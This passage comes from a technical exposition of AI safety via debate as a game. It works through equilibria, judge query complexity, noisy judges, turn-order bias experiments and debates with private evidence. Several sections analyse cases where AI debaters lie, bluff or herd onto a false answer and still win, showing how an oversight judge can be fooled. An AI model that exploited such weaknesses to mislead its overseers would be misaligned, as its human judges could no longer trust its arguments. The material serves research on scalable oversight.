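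Both debaters see the whole debate and can follow the simulation without knowing the judge's choice. If Bob notices a lie that the judge has missed, he can concede the round so that the judge doesn't get stuck in a round that never ends. With four places to check, Gezer's bound implies that a false claim survives a round with probability at most 7/8, so 35 rounds reduce the error to below one percent.

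#### A judge who interrupts

A hidden judge may reveal information about which judge it is during the debate, for example by asking a question that both debaters hear. Suppose that before Alice speaks, Judge 1 asks about the tests with probability 0.8 and Judge 2 with probability 0.2. After the question, both debaters think that they face Judge 1 with probability 0.8, so they average the two tables with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Alice can now guarantee 0.36 with a1 and only 0.28 with a2, so she cites the tests. If no question comes, the debaters probably face Judge 2, so Alice cites the review and can guarantee 0.52. The question comes half the time, so the value is the average of 0.36 and 0.52, which is 0.44.

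Backward induction treats the question as a chance move that both debaters see, and uses the updated averages at the leaves that follow. This works because the update depends only on the judge's habits. Neither debater knows more about the judge than the other does, so their statements give no further clues about the judge.

#### A judge whom one debater knows

Now suppose that only Alice learns who the judge is. She speaks first, and Bob hears her argument. He still can't tell "Judge 1, a1" from "Judge 2, a1", but this now matters because Alice can choose a different argument for each judge. We can no longer move the judge's assignment to the end of the game, so the imperfect information is no longer just a result of how the game is written.

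Alice has four pure strategies. The table gives her win probability when Bob replies as well as he can:

| With Judge 1 | With Judge 2 | Alice wins with probability |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | a1 | 0.3 |
| a2 | a2 | 0.4 |
| a2 | a1 | 0.2 |
| a1 | a2 | 0.5 |

Alice's best plan is to cite the tests to Judge 1 and the review to Judge 2. Bob can infer the judge from her choice, and he replies to a1 with b2 and to a2 with b1. Alice then wins with probability 0.4 before Judge 1 and 0.6 before Judge 2, or 0.5 on average. If she switched arguments against these replies, her probability of winning would be only 0.2 before either judge. Bob can't improve either, because he already gives the better reply for each judge. The two plans therefore form a pure equilibrium, and Alice's private knowledge has raised the value from 0.4 to 0.5.

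Imperfect information does not always force the debaters to randomise. Here they have no need to, because Bob's best rebuttal to each argument is the same for both judges, so Alice has nothing to hide from him. For the same reason, Bob would gain nothing from knowing the judge:

| Who knows the judge | Value when Alice speaks first |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 0.4 |
| Only Bob | 0.4 |
| Only Alice | 0.5 |
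| Both debaters | 0.5 |

With other numbers, the best rebuttal might depend on the judge, and Alice might have to randomise to keep Bob guessing.

Ordinary backward induction no longer works in this game, even though the solution is simple. The value of Bob's position after a1 depends on the probability that he faces Judge 1. That probability depends on Alice's strategy, which the calculation was supposed to find. It is one half if she always plays a1, and one if she plays it only when facing Judge 1.

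### Random moves and PSPACE

Randomness that both debaters see does not change the class of problems a debate can settle. Feigenbaum describes several games that differ from ordinary debate and still lead to PSPACE. In Christos Papadimitriou's "games against nature", Bob chooses his statements by tossing coins. If the answer is yes, Alice must have a strategy that wins with probability at least 1/2, and if it is no, every strategy she has must win with probability below 1/2. Such a game stays within PSPACE because the branch-by-branch calculation can average over Bob's moves instead of taking the minimum. Surprisingly, the game also covers all of PSPACE, even though Bob isn't trying to win.

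With a threshold of exactly 1/2, the best win probabilities for a true and a false claim may be almost equal. *Arthur–Merlin games* require a clear gap, with a win probability of at least 2/3 if the answer is yes and at most 1/3 if it is no. Later results showed that these games also cover PSPACE when the number of rounds can grow polynomially. In theory, then, a designer can replace a game that has a tiny margin with a different game that has a large one.

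The judge can also use randomness to read less of the debate. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) imagine a voter who is too busy to follow a debate and samples a few random sound bites. They prove that a judge who tosses a number of coins proportional to log n and reads a constant number of bits of the debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. The debater defending a true claim can always win, and when the claim is false, good play by the other side limits the chance of a wrong verdict to one half.

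The debaters make this possible by writing their statements in an error-correcting code, in which changing one bit of a message changes much of the encoded string. At the end, the debater defending the claim adds a proof that a judge who had read everything would have ruled in its favour, or that the opponent had encoded its statements badly. The proof is written so that the judge can check it by sampling.

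*Random Debaters and the Hardness of Approximating Stochastic Functions*, by Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, studies debates in which one debater picks at random from its legal moves. Feigenbaum reports that the class of problems these debates can decide is still PSPACE. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* gives much shorter debates for a judge who reads only a small part of the debate. If a circuit of size s defines an ordinary debate, the version for this judge has a length of about s times a power of log s.

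Condon and colleagues note that letting the debaters themselves randomise would not change the complexity class, because a game of perfect information always has optimal pure strategies. Feigenbaum knew of no class that matches imperfect-information games as robustly as PSPACE matches perfect-information games, and several versions of imperfect-information games correspond to classes thought to be larger than PSPACE.

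### How little a judge has to read

Condon's judge can read the whole question, but only the bits of the debate are counted. A person who supervises an AI system may not have time to read the whole question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore count every bit that the judge reads, from both the input and the transcript. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits a judge needs to read to always reach the right verdict, provided the honest debater plays well. The debate itself can be any length.

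Their main protocol works on a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that computes the answer. Alice claims the output is 0, and Bob claims it is 1.

1. Alice writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, or to the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1.
3. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value that Alice gave for that gate, and the values of its two inputs.
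4. Bob wins if the gate is wrong or if he has pointed to an output of 1. Otherwise Alice wins.

A pointer to one of s gates takes log₂ s bits, so the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits in total, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the technique cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater. Both debaters see every move, so the game has perfect information.

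The same trick works for other debates. In an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's program can be written as a circuit. Alice writes out the output of every gate when the circuit runs on the transcript, Bob points to a mistake, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n. Conversely, every problem that debates can settle with that many bits read belongs to PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class in which the judge also receives a table of advice that depends only on the length of the input.

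Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit input, for example. By their bounds, 20 is the minimum for a question whose answer can depend on any of the million bits. If the circuit had a trillion gates, their protocol would still need only 43 queries.

Tossing coins hardly helps this judge. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take, for each input bit, two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different answers. They construct a single transcript that fits both, with Alice as the honest debater on one input and Bob on the other. The judge can tell the two inputs apart only by reading that bit. Condon's judge avoids this limit because the input bits it reads aren't counted.

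These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes about a single gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading. Checking one step of an argument in English may also require background that the judge would have to read first. A judge who can follow only three statements at a time is powerful enough in theory, but Irving and colleagues thought people might find judging this way unnatural and make more errors.

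### What noise costs

A noisy judge can make the equilibrium harder to find without changing it. Suppose the judge of the software debate ignores the transcript 80 percent of the time and tosses a fair coin instead. Each win probability p becomes 0.2p + 0.4. If Alice speaks first, her two arguments now give her win probabilities of 0.46 and 0.48 instead of 0.3 and 0.4. She should still cite the review, but choosing the wrong argument lowers her chance of winning by only 2 percentage points instead of 10.

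A smaller margin makes an approximate equilibrium less informative. Suppose training finds an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.05. Without the noise, Alice can't be citing the tests while Bob plays his best replies, because she could gain 0.1 by switching. With the noise, she could gain only 0.02, so an ε-equilibrium can include the worse argument. Telling the two arguments apart also takes about 25 times as many judged debates, since the number grows with the inverse square of the margin.

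Noise that affects some transcripts more than others can change the equilibrium. If the judge understands everything except the exchange of a1 and b2, and tosses a fair coin whenever it comes up, the value of that leaf rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Citing the tests now guarantees Alice 0.5, so she switches to that argument, where the judge can't follow Bob's best rebuttal.

Random checks have a similar drawback. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the judge checks only the sub-claim that Bob picks in the last round. If each of his random picks is guaranteed only a 1/4 chance of finding a false sub-claim, as in their example, three rounds guarantee only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. If Alice loses only when the final check fails, a liar could win up to 63 debates out of 64, while an honest Alice wins them all. Li and colleagues compensate by running the debate many times. This still takes little work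 compared with checking everything, since three rounds with 99 sub-claims at each step would produce almost a million sub-claims. They also prove that if nothing is known about the structure of the human judgments, no protocol can do fundamentally better.

Small errors can add up in long arguments too. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* models human judgment as a random answer to each query. In a task with a thousand steps, shifting the probability at every step by a tenth of a percentage point could in the worst case reverse the final answer. The paper therefore assumes that the final probability moves by at most K times the largest shift in any single judgment. In its example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and leaves one out, claiming that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, raters look at that one study, and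 Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

The number of human judgments then depends on K and not on the length of the task, but the guarantee is weaker than without noise. The honest debater is guaranteed only a 60 percent chance of winning each debate. That is enough if the debates can be repeated independently, since the majority verdict of 101 debates would be right about 98 percent of the time. The protocol also requires questioning separated copies of the debaters, so it does not have perfect information.

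Irving and colleagues mention one possible benefit of noise when they discuss the order of speaking. If a judge always rules for whoever is slightly ahead, a small advantage from speaking second could decide every close debate. With enough noise, the same advantage changes the win probability only a little, and the verdicts over many debates work like a score.

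## Debaters who speak at the same time

A simultaneous turn has the same effect as a hidden move. In the debate about the safety of a piece of software, Bob must choose one rebuttal without having heard Alice's argument. Her win probabilities are the same as before:

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

No pair of definite choices is stable. If Alice always cites the tests (a1), Bob does best with b2. She would then switch to the review (a2), he would switch to b1, and she would go back to a1. The debaters have to randomise in any equilibrium of this game.

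### Solving the software debate

Suppose Alice plays a1 with probability p and a2 otherwise. Against b1 she wins with probability 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which equals 0.4 + 0.5p. Against b2 she wins with probability 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), which equals 0.7 − 0.4p. Since she does not know which rebuttal is coming, she can guarantee herself only the smaller of these two probabilities.

| Probability of a1 | Against b1 | Against b2 | Guaranteed |
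|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.567 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Raising p helps her against b1 and hurts her against b2, so her guarantee is highest where the two numbers are equal, at p = 1/3.

Bob can do the same calculation. If he plays b1 with probability q, Alice wins with probability 0.3 + 0.6q when she plays a1 and 0.7 − 0.3q when she plays a2. These are equal at q = 4/9, where both are again about 0.567. Alice can guarantee at least this probability of winning and Bob can prevent her from getting a higher one, so it is the value of the game.

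A formula solves any two-by-two table without a pure equilibrium. If the top row is w, x and the bottom row is y, z, let D = w − x − y + z. Alice plays the top row with probability (z − y)/D, Bob plays the left column with probability (z − x)/D, and the value is (wz − xy)/D. Larger tables need linear programming, a standard method for finding the best mixture under several constraints. If a debate has several simultaneous rounds and both debaters read everything after each round, we can solve the last round first and enter its value in the table for the round before.

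A language model can randomise by sampling its output, but it has to randomise on each question separately. If a model cites tests on a third of all questions but always gives the same argument on the same question, an opponent who has learned its habits can still predict what it will argue.

### When a pure equilibrium exists

The value of 0.567 lies between the values of the two debates with a visible order, which are 0.4 if Alice speaks first and 0.7 if Bob does. This holds for any table. If W(a, b) is Alice's win probability when she plays a and Bob plays b, and v is the value of the simultaneous game, then

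max over a of min over b of W(a, b) ≤ v ≤ min over b of max over a of W(a, b).

The left-hand side is what Alice gets if she speaks first and Bob replies as well as he can. In the simultaneous game, she can get at least this much by making the same argument, because Bob cannot do better against it without hearing it first. The right-hand side is what she gets if Bob speaks first. In the simultaneous game, he can prevent her from getting more than this by making the same rebuttal.

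A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the two sides are equal. The table then has a *saddle point*, an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Suppose rebuttal b2 also refuted the argument from the review, so that the bottom right entry fell from 0.7 to 0.2. Then 0.3 would be a saddle point. Alice would always play a1, Bob would always play b2, and the value would be 0.3 whether they spoke in turn or together.

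Without a saddle point, the result can depend on chance even if the judge never decides randomly. If each rebuttal completely defeated one argument and failed against the other, the debate would be a form of Matching Pennies. Each debater would win half the time, depending on whether Bob picked the right rebuttal. A single verdict would then be weaker evidence about the question than in a visible debate with a clear winner.

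### Finding the best definite plan

A designer may want to know how well a debater can do without randomising, since a single plan is easier to inspect than a mixture of plans. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen give a fast method for this in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, which applies to games with perfect recall and no chance moves. A debate can meet these conditions if its judge is deterministic or randomises only at the verdict.

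To find Alice's best pure strategy:

1. Treat Bob as if he saw every earlier move.
2. Work backwards from the leaves. At each of Bob's positions, take the smallest value he can reach.
3. At each of Alice's information sets, find the worst value that each move could lead to from any history in the set. Choose the move whose worst value is largest.

In the software debate, Alice's worst value is 0.3 if she plays a1 and 0.4 if she plays a2, so she plays a2. By the same method with the roles reversed, Bob plays b2, which limits Alice to at most 0.7. Since 0.4 and 0.7 differ, there is no pure equilibrium. If the two numbers were equal, the two plans would form a pure equilibrium.

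The method takes time proportional to the size of the game tree. Hansen and colleagues extend it to list every leaf that a pure equilibrium can reach, also in linear time.

Letting Bob see Alice's hidden moves in step 1 gives him no extra advantage if her plan is pure and the game has no chance moves. The calculation finds the plan that does best against the worst possible opponent, and such an opponent already knows the plan. He can therefore predict everything she will say and prepare his replies.

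This reasoning fails once chance moves are hidden from Bob, because knowing Alice's plan no longer tells him what has happened. Hansen and colleagues report a proof by Blair and others that finding a best pure strategy is then *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into groups with equal sums.

In a small example game, chance draws one of several files, with probability proportional to its length. Alice sees the file and puts it in the left or the right drawer. Bob, who has seen neither the file nor Alice's choice, guesses the drawer, and Alice wins if he is wrong. A pure strategy for Alice assigns each file to a drawer in advance, and Bob's best reply is to name the drawer with the greater total length. Alice therefore has a pure strategy that guarantees a win probability of one half only if the files can be split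 between the drawers so that the total lengths are equal. No known method can decide in polynomial time, for every list of lengths, whether such a split exists.

If Alice may randomise, the game is trivial, because she can toss a coin to choose the drawer. More generally, Hansen and colleagues cite Koller and Megiddo's result that an equilibrium in mixed strategies can be found in polynomial time for any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, even one with chance moves. If each round of a debate becomes public, random draws that both debaters see do not cause this difficulty, since one can still work backwards a round at a time.

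### Why designers accept hidden moves

Designers choose simultaneous turns mainly to remove the advantage of speaking first or last. In self-play, speaking order is the main difference between two copies of one model, and simultaneous turns give both the same role.

Irving and colleagues warn that the resulting game may be noisier or harder to learn, because "we have replaced optimal play with general Nash equilibria". In a debate with visible moves, a debater always has a best statement, whatever the opponent plans to do elsewhere in the tree. In the simultaneous software debate, Alice's best argument depends on how often Bob plays each rebuttal. At equilibrium, both of her arguments win equally often, so she has no incentive to keep playing a1 exactly a third of the time. If she starts playing it half the time, her win probability stays the same until Bob notices and switches to b2, and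 then it falls to 0.5. Training can cycle as each debater adapts to the other, which also affects how many judged debates it needs.

The alternatives keep every move visible, but they have costs of their own:

| Rule | Alice wins the software debate with probability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous turns | 0.567 | The debaters have to randomise |
| A public coin toss decides the order | 0.55 | Each debate still favours one side |
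| Two debates, one in each order | 0.55 on average | The judge reads twice as much |
| Handicap points for the disadvantaged side | Depends on the handicap | The judge has to give scores, and the right handicap varies |

The coin toss and the simultaneous debate are both fair to the debaters but have different values, because the value of a simultaneous game need not be halfway between the values of the two visible orders. A fair debate also need not have a value of one half. Alice has a slightly stronger case here, and the rule about turns should not remove that advantage.

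Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first is reasonable for training, because it takes little computation and its effect averages out over many debates. When a single verdict matters, it is better to run the debate in both orders, so that the toss can't decide the result. But if the judge gives one verdict on both debates together, they become parts of one game. That game has hidden moves again if separate copies of a model write for each debate without seeing the other.

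A handicap is the hardest option to get right. In Irving and colleagues' four-pixel experiment, moving second helped the honest debater much more when the liar had not committed to a digit than when it had, so a handicap fitted to one version would have been badly wrong for the other.

Simultaneous turns also make it easier to correct for a judge's possible bias towards the speech it reads first or last. If neither speech replies to the other, the experimenter can show them in both orders and average the verdicts. In a sequential debate, swapping the speeches would put replies before the arguments they answer.

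### Feature debates

A large advantage from speaking last can also be a sign that a debate is not tracking the truth. Kovařík and Carey show this in *feature debate*, a simplified version of their general model. A world is an infinite list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question is what value some function f of these features takes, also between 0 and 1. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the features would be the pixels.

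The debaters see the whole world and simultaneously answer with numbers a₁ and a₂. A coin toss decides who argues first, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They can't lie about a feature, since the judge could check it. The judge knows how likely each world was at the start and ends with a belief m, the average value of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features. This judge doesn't consider that the debaters chose what to reveal. Alice's payoff is

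|m − a₂| − |m − a₁|,

and Bob's is the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants the judge's belief to be close to its own answer and far from the opponent's.

#### The interval of optimal answers

Once the answers are known, the debater who gave the higher number tries to push the belief up and the other tries to push it down. Let L be the final belief when the debater pushing down argues second, and U the final belief when the debater pushing up argues second. L is never greater than U, by the same inequality that showed the simultaneous software debate lies between the two visible ones. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers from L to U.

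Suppose L = 0.3 and U = 0.7, and Alice answers 0.4 while Bob answers 0.6. If Bob argues second, the belief ends at 0.7 and he gains 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If Alice argues second, it ends at 0.3 and she gains 0.2. Before the coin toss, each debater's expected gain is 0, and neither can raise it by changing their answer. If Bob answered 0.9, for example, he would gain 0.1 when arguing second and lose 0.5 when arguing first, so he would lose 0.2 on average.

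As long as both answers are in the interval, the debater who argues second gains |a₁ − a₂|. Because a coin toss decides who argues second, the debaters can answer without randomising. If Bob always argued second, he would want his answer to be far from Alice's, and she would want hers to be close to his. In equilibrium he would choose 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, she could answer 0.5, and he would gain 0.2 on average.

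#### A warning that works in one direction

The debate may produce any answer in the interval, and the truth may lie anywhere inside or outside it. The worst error is therefore at least half the interval's width, and equals half only if the truth is exactly in the middle. Kovařík and Carey draw from this the practical rule that a debate is probably far from promoting the truth if reversing the order of argument makes a large difference to the payoffs.

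A small difference proves much less. If two debaters give nearly the same answer, the order of speaking will have almost no effect, however wide the interval is. The interval can also be a single point that is not the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 1 only if N + 1 features all have their highest possible value, and the judge thinks this almost impossible for any feature it has not seen. If they all do, the honest debater can reveal only N of them, and the opponent reveals irrelevant features. The judge still believes the answer is 0, whichever debater speaks first, and the error is as large as possible.

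*Parity* (XOR) questions show both problems. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is 1 if an odd number of K particular features are 1, and 0 otherwise. As long as one of the K features is hidden, the judge considers odd and even equally likely. A debater who can reveal all K features without the opponent's help can settle the question. If K is larger than N, the opponent can always keep one hidden, so the only optimal answer is 1/2. That answer is off by 1/2 in every world, and reversing the order would not reveal any problem.

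If the judge instead expects almost every feature to be 0, the result can depend entirely on who speaks last. For example, suppose ten relevant features each had a one percent chance of being 1 but all happen to be 1, and each debater can reveal three features. Each relevant feature revealed reverses the judge's belief, because the judge expects the remaining ones to be 0. The last speaker can therefore leave the judge's belief in "odd" either below 0.1 or above 0.9 by choosing whether to reveal a relevant or an irrelevant feature.

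Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each debater then reveals its N strongest pieces whatever the opponent does, so order makes no difference and there is one optimal answer. The remaining error comes from evidence that neither side had time to mention. Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate always finds the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater alone can reveal them all.

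### Answers given one after another

Letting debaters see earlier opening answers removes the hidden moves from that stage, but it can lead them to copy one another's false answers. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies n AI agents that all know the correct answer to a question and commit to an answer in sequence, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge has to accept their answer. Otherwise, each agent presents one piece of evidence for its answer in every round, and the judge then picks the answer that seems more likely and randomly selects one of the agents who gave it.

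Each agent receives 1 if the judge picks it, plus a small amount ε if the judge's answer is correct. A negative ε means that the agent slightly prefers the judge to be wrong. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the answer it supports, or 1 + λ if that answer is true, so a positive λ means that the truth is slightly easier to defend. With two possible answers and enough rounds, Sornwanee proves the following:

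| | Even number of agents | Odd number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Truth easier to defend, agents prefer the judge to be wrong | All tell the truth | All lie |
| Truth harder to defend, agents prefer the judge to be right | All lie | All tell the truth |

The answer with more supporters has more evidence behind it and wins, so λ matters only in a tie. With two agents and a positive λ, Bob loses if he contradicts a true answer and wins if he contradicts a false one. Alice therefore tells the truth, and Bob agrees with her. With three agents, a tie is impossible. Each agent mainly wants to be in the majority, and the small preference ε determines which majority forms. If the first agent told the truth, the second would lie, expecting the third to join it, so the first lies too.

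The result depends on λ and ε having opposite signs. If the truth is easier to defend and the agents also prefer the judge to be right, the same reasoning implies that they will be honest however many there are. With two debaters who care only about winning, ε is 0, so the sign of λ determines whether they are honest. The model's prediction for standard debate therefore depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

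Whether agents can see each other's answers before giving their own also matters, but only with more than two agents. If two agents answer simultaneously and the truth is easier to defend, each does best by telling the truth, whatever the other says. With three or more, everyone telling the truth and everyone lying are both equilibria, because a lone dissenter always loses.

The judge is the least realistic part of the model. It counts pieces of evidence, gives them almost equal weight and, like the judge in feature debates, ignores that the agents selected them. Three agents repeating a lie would persuade it more than one agent with a decisive proof. The debates may also have to be long. The theorem requires 22 rounds if the judge starts out 90 percent sure of one answer and λ is 0.1. The even case with a positive λ does not depend on ε, so a designer who thinks the truth is easier to defend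 but doesn't know what the agents prefer has a reason to use two agents.

### Experiments on turn order

Speaking second can change a debate because the speaker has heard the opponent and because the judge reads the speeches in a particular order. The information sets represent only the first of these effects. Reading order affects the judge's verdicts, and it can matter even if the debaters wrote simultaneously. Kovařík and Carey mention that some real debates might favour the first speaker because early information anchors the judge.

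Early experiments with language models mostly used simultaneous turns. Khan and colleagues (2024) used them and swapped the order in which the judge saw the speeches. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from the same year, compared simultaneous turns with sequential ones and found little difference in the results. The judge could still be biased towards one position. A judge who favours the second speaker helps the honest debater when it speaks second and hurts it when it speaks first, so the effects can cancel out in the average accuracy.

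*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined who won debates between language models. Four models debated 145 questions without a factual answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. Each debater gave three speeches of about 200 words. In the sequential format, each pair of models held 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would give the second speaker about 145 wins. The second speaker won significantly more than that in five of the six pairings.

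Speaking order may not have caused all of this. The first speaker chose which side to defend after reading a description of the judge that Carro and colleagues had written to conflict with that model's own views. The models often picked the side that would please such a judge, but the actual judge had instructions to be objective. The same experiments found that models are less persuasive when they argue against their own views, so first speakers may have chosen weaker positions and left the better ones to their opponents. The judge also chose the same side in about 86 percent of the sequential debates on a given question, which suggests that the side mattered more than who defended it.

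The format also affected how the models compared. OpenAI's o3 came first in both formats, but GPT-4o's Elo rating, a measure also used in chess, was 6 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash's in the sequential debates and 53 points above it in the simultaneous ones. A 53-point lead corresponds to winning about 58 percent of the time.

Later experimenters have avoided sequential turns because of this bias. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used simultaneous debates of three turns per debater, citing Carro and colleagues' finding.

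Human judges may have the opposite bias, favoring the debater who speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) showed each of 369 people one debate about a detective story. Two language models took turns accusing different suspects, and most of the debates contained a rhetorical trick such as jargon or padding. The judges identified the culprit 63 percent of the time when the model accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the debates without tricks, which 72 people judged, the figures were 75 and 32 percent.

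Liu and colleagues balanced the speaking order by having the truthful side speak first in two stories and second in the other two. But the order never changed within a story, and some stories were much harder than others. Among the judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 29 percent on one story to 72 percent on another. If the truthful side spoke first in the two easier stories, that alone could produce a gap of this size. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

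Speaking first is also an advantage when debaters try to persuade each other instead of a judge. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, had pairs of agents running on the same language model argue until one convinced the other. The agent that opened the discussion won between 58 and 69 percent of the time, depending on the model and the side it defended. This may be because language models tend to agree with positions they have just read. In *When Order Matters* (2026), models of different strengths worked together on an answer. When the strong model spoke first instead of last, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate.

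These settings differ too much to give a general estimate of the advantage's size or even its direction. If a designer measured the advantage with a language model as judge, then used that measurement to handicap one debater in front of human judges, the handicap could make the imbalance worse.

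## Debaters who know different facts

A private fact is a chance move that one debater sees and the other doesn't. Chance draws a state of the world before the debate, and each debater learns part of it. Game theorists call what a player has learned the player's *type*, and they call a game with types a *Bayesian game*.

When debaters speak simultaneously, each move is hidden for only one turn. A private fact can stay hidden for the whole debate, though anything Alice says may give Bob a clue to it. She gave him such a clue in the software debate, when only she knew the judge, but it did her no harm and neither debater had to randomise. A clue could hurt her more if her secret is that her evidence is weak.

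### A debate with bluffing

Suppose Alice has evidence that a piece of software is safe. The evidence is sound with probability 1/2, and only Alice knows whether it is. She can make a modest claim or a strong one. If she makes a modest claim, she wins with probability 0.4, whether or not the evidence is sound. If she makes a strong claim and Bob doesn't challenge it, she wins with probability 0.8. If he does challenge it, the judge examines the evidence, and Alice wins if it is sound and loses if it isn't.

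```
                      Chance
                 /              \
          sound (1/2)       unsound (1/2)
               |                  |
             Alice              Alice
            /     \            /     \
       modest    strong    strong    modest
        0.4        |          |        0.4
                  Bob . . . . Bob
                 /   \       /   \
             pass  challenge pass  challenge
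             0.8     1       0.8     0
```

With sound evidence, Alice always makes the strong claim, since it wins with probability 0.8 or 1 instead of 0.4. She only has to decide whether to bluff, which means making the strong claim with unsound evidence. These are her win probabilities, averaged over sound and unsound evidence:

| | Bob lets strong claims pass | Bob challenges them |
|---|---|---|
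| Alice never bluffs | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Alice always bluffs | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The table has no saddle point, so the game has no pure equilibrium. If Alice never bluffs, Bob has no reason to challenge her, and a bluff would then win 80 percent of the time. If she always bluffs, half of her strong claims are false, so Bob challenges them all and her bluffs always lose.

In equilibrium, each debater randomises so that the other has nothing to gain by switching. If Alice bluffs with probability b when her evidence is unsound, a fraction 1/(1 + b) of her strong claims are sound, which is also the probability that a strong claim survives a challenge. Bob does equally well by challenging or passing when this fraction is 0.8, so b = 1/4. If Bob challenges with probability c, a bluff wins with probability 0.8(1 − c). A modest claim wins with probability 0.4, so Alice does equally well with either when c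 = 1/2.

Alice therefore bluffs a quarter of the time when her evidence is unsound, and Bob challenges half of her strong claims. She wins with probability 0.9 when the evidence is sound and 0.4 when it isn't, so the value is 0.65. If Bob also knew whether the evidence was sound, he would challenge only false claims, Alice would stop bluffing, and the value would fall to 0.6.

Bluffing helps Alice when her evidence is sound, because Bob then challenges half of her true claims and loses. When her evidence is unsound, she wins 40 percent of the debates whether or not she bluffs.

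| Who knows whether the evidence is sound | Value |
|---|---|
| Neither debater | 0.5 |
| Only Bob | 0.4 |
| Only Alice | 0.65 |
| Both debaters | 0.6 |

One strong claim in five is false in this game's only equilibrium, and Alice wins with a false strong claim in 5 percent of all debates. This is not the honest equilibrium Irving and colleagues hoped for. Bob can refute any lie with one challenge, but he doesn't know which claims are lies, and he gives up a 20 percent chance of winning whenever he challenges a true one. Kovařík and Carey can leave lies out of feature debates because both debaters see the whole world, so either could point out a lie for the judge to test.

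A more sceptical judge would make the problem worse. If unchallenged strong claims won only 60 percent of the time, Bob would have less reason to challenge them. Alice would bluff in two thirds of the debates where her evidence was unsound, and false strong claims would win 13 percent of all debates. A judge who examined the evidence behind every strong claim would end the bluffing, but would have to examine evidence in half of all debates, compared with 31 percent when Bob decides which claims to challenge.

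### Claims that nobody can check

Bob's challenge works because the judge can find out whether the evidence is sound. Without that check, Alice would always make the strong claim, and the judge would learn nothing from it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss whose result nobody reveals to the judge. Debating how the coin landed is useless because Alice can make the same arguments for heads either way, so the verdict cannot depend on the result. For this reason, their proposal lets debaters reveal parts of a question too large for the judge to read, but only if they cannot falsify what they reveal.

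Economists call costless, uncheckable messages *cheap talk*. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) compares debate between AI agents to a cheap-talk game. Such a game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the senders want to persuade rather than inform, so their messages are unrelated to the correct answer.

Claims the judge cannot check can still be useful when one speaker is ignorant. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), an expert knows a number between −1 and 1, a quack does not, and the judge doesn't know which speaker is which. The two speakers make their claims at the same time. In one equilibrium, the expert reports the true number and the quack names one at random. No other equilibrium is better for the judge, even if the rules allow a longer and more elaborate debate. Once the expert's strategy is fixed, the judge and the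 quack are playing a zero-sum game, in which the judge gains nothing by committing to a decision rule in advance.

### Evidence that debaters can prove

Private facts are much less harmful if the debater who knows them can prove them. Suppose a test report gives the software a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, all equally likely. Alice has the report and may show it or stay silent, but she can't forge it. Her probability of winning equals the score the judge then expects.

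If Alice never showed the report, the judge would expect the average score, 0.6. Alice would then do better by showing a score of 0.8 or 1. Once she shows those, silence means that the score is at most 0.6, and the judge expects 0.4. She would then show a 0.6 as well. That lowers the expected score after silence to 0.3, so she would also show a 0.4. She now stays silent only when she has the lowest score, so the judge can infer that score from her silence.

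Economists call this process *unravelling*. A classic source for it is Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*. It requires several conditions:

- Alice certainly has the report, and the judge knows this.
- She can show it at no cost and cannot alter it.
- The judge knows which scores she would like to show.
- The judge notices her silence and treats it as bad news.

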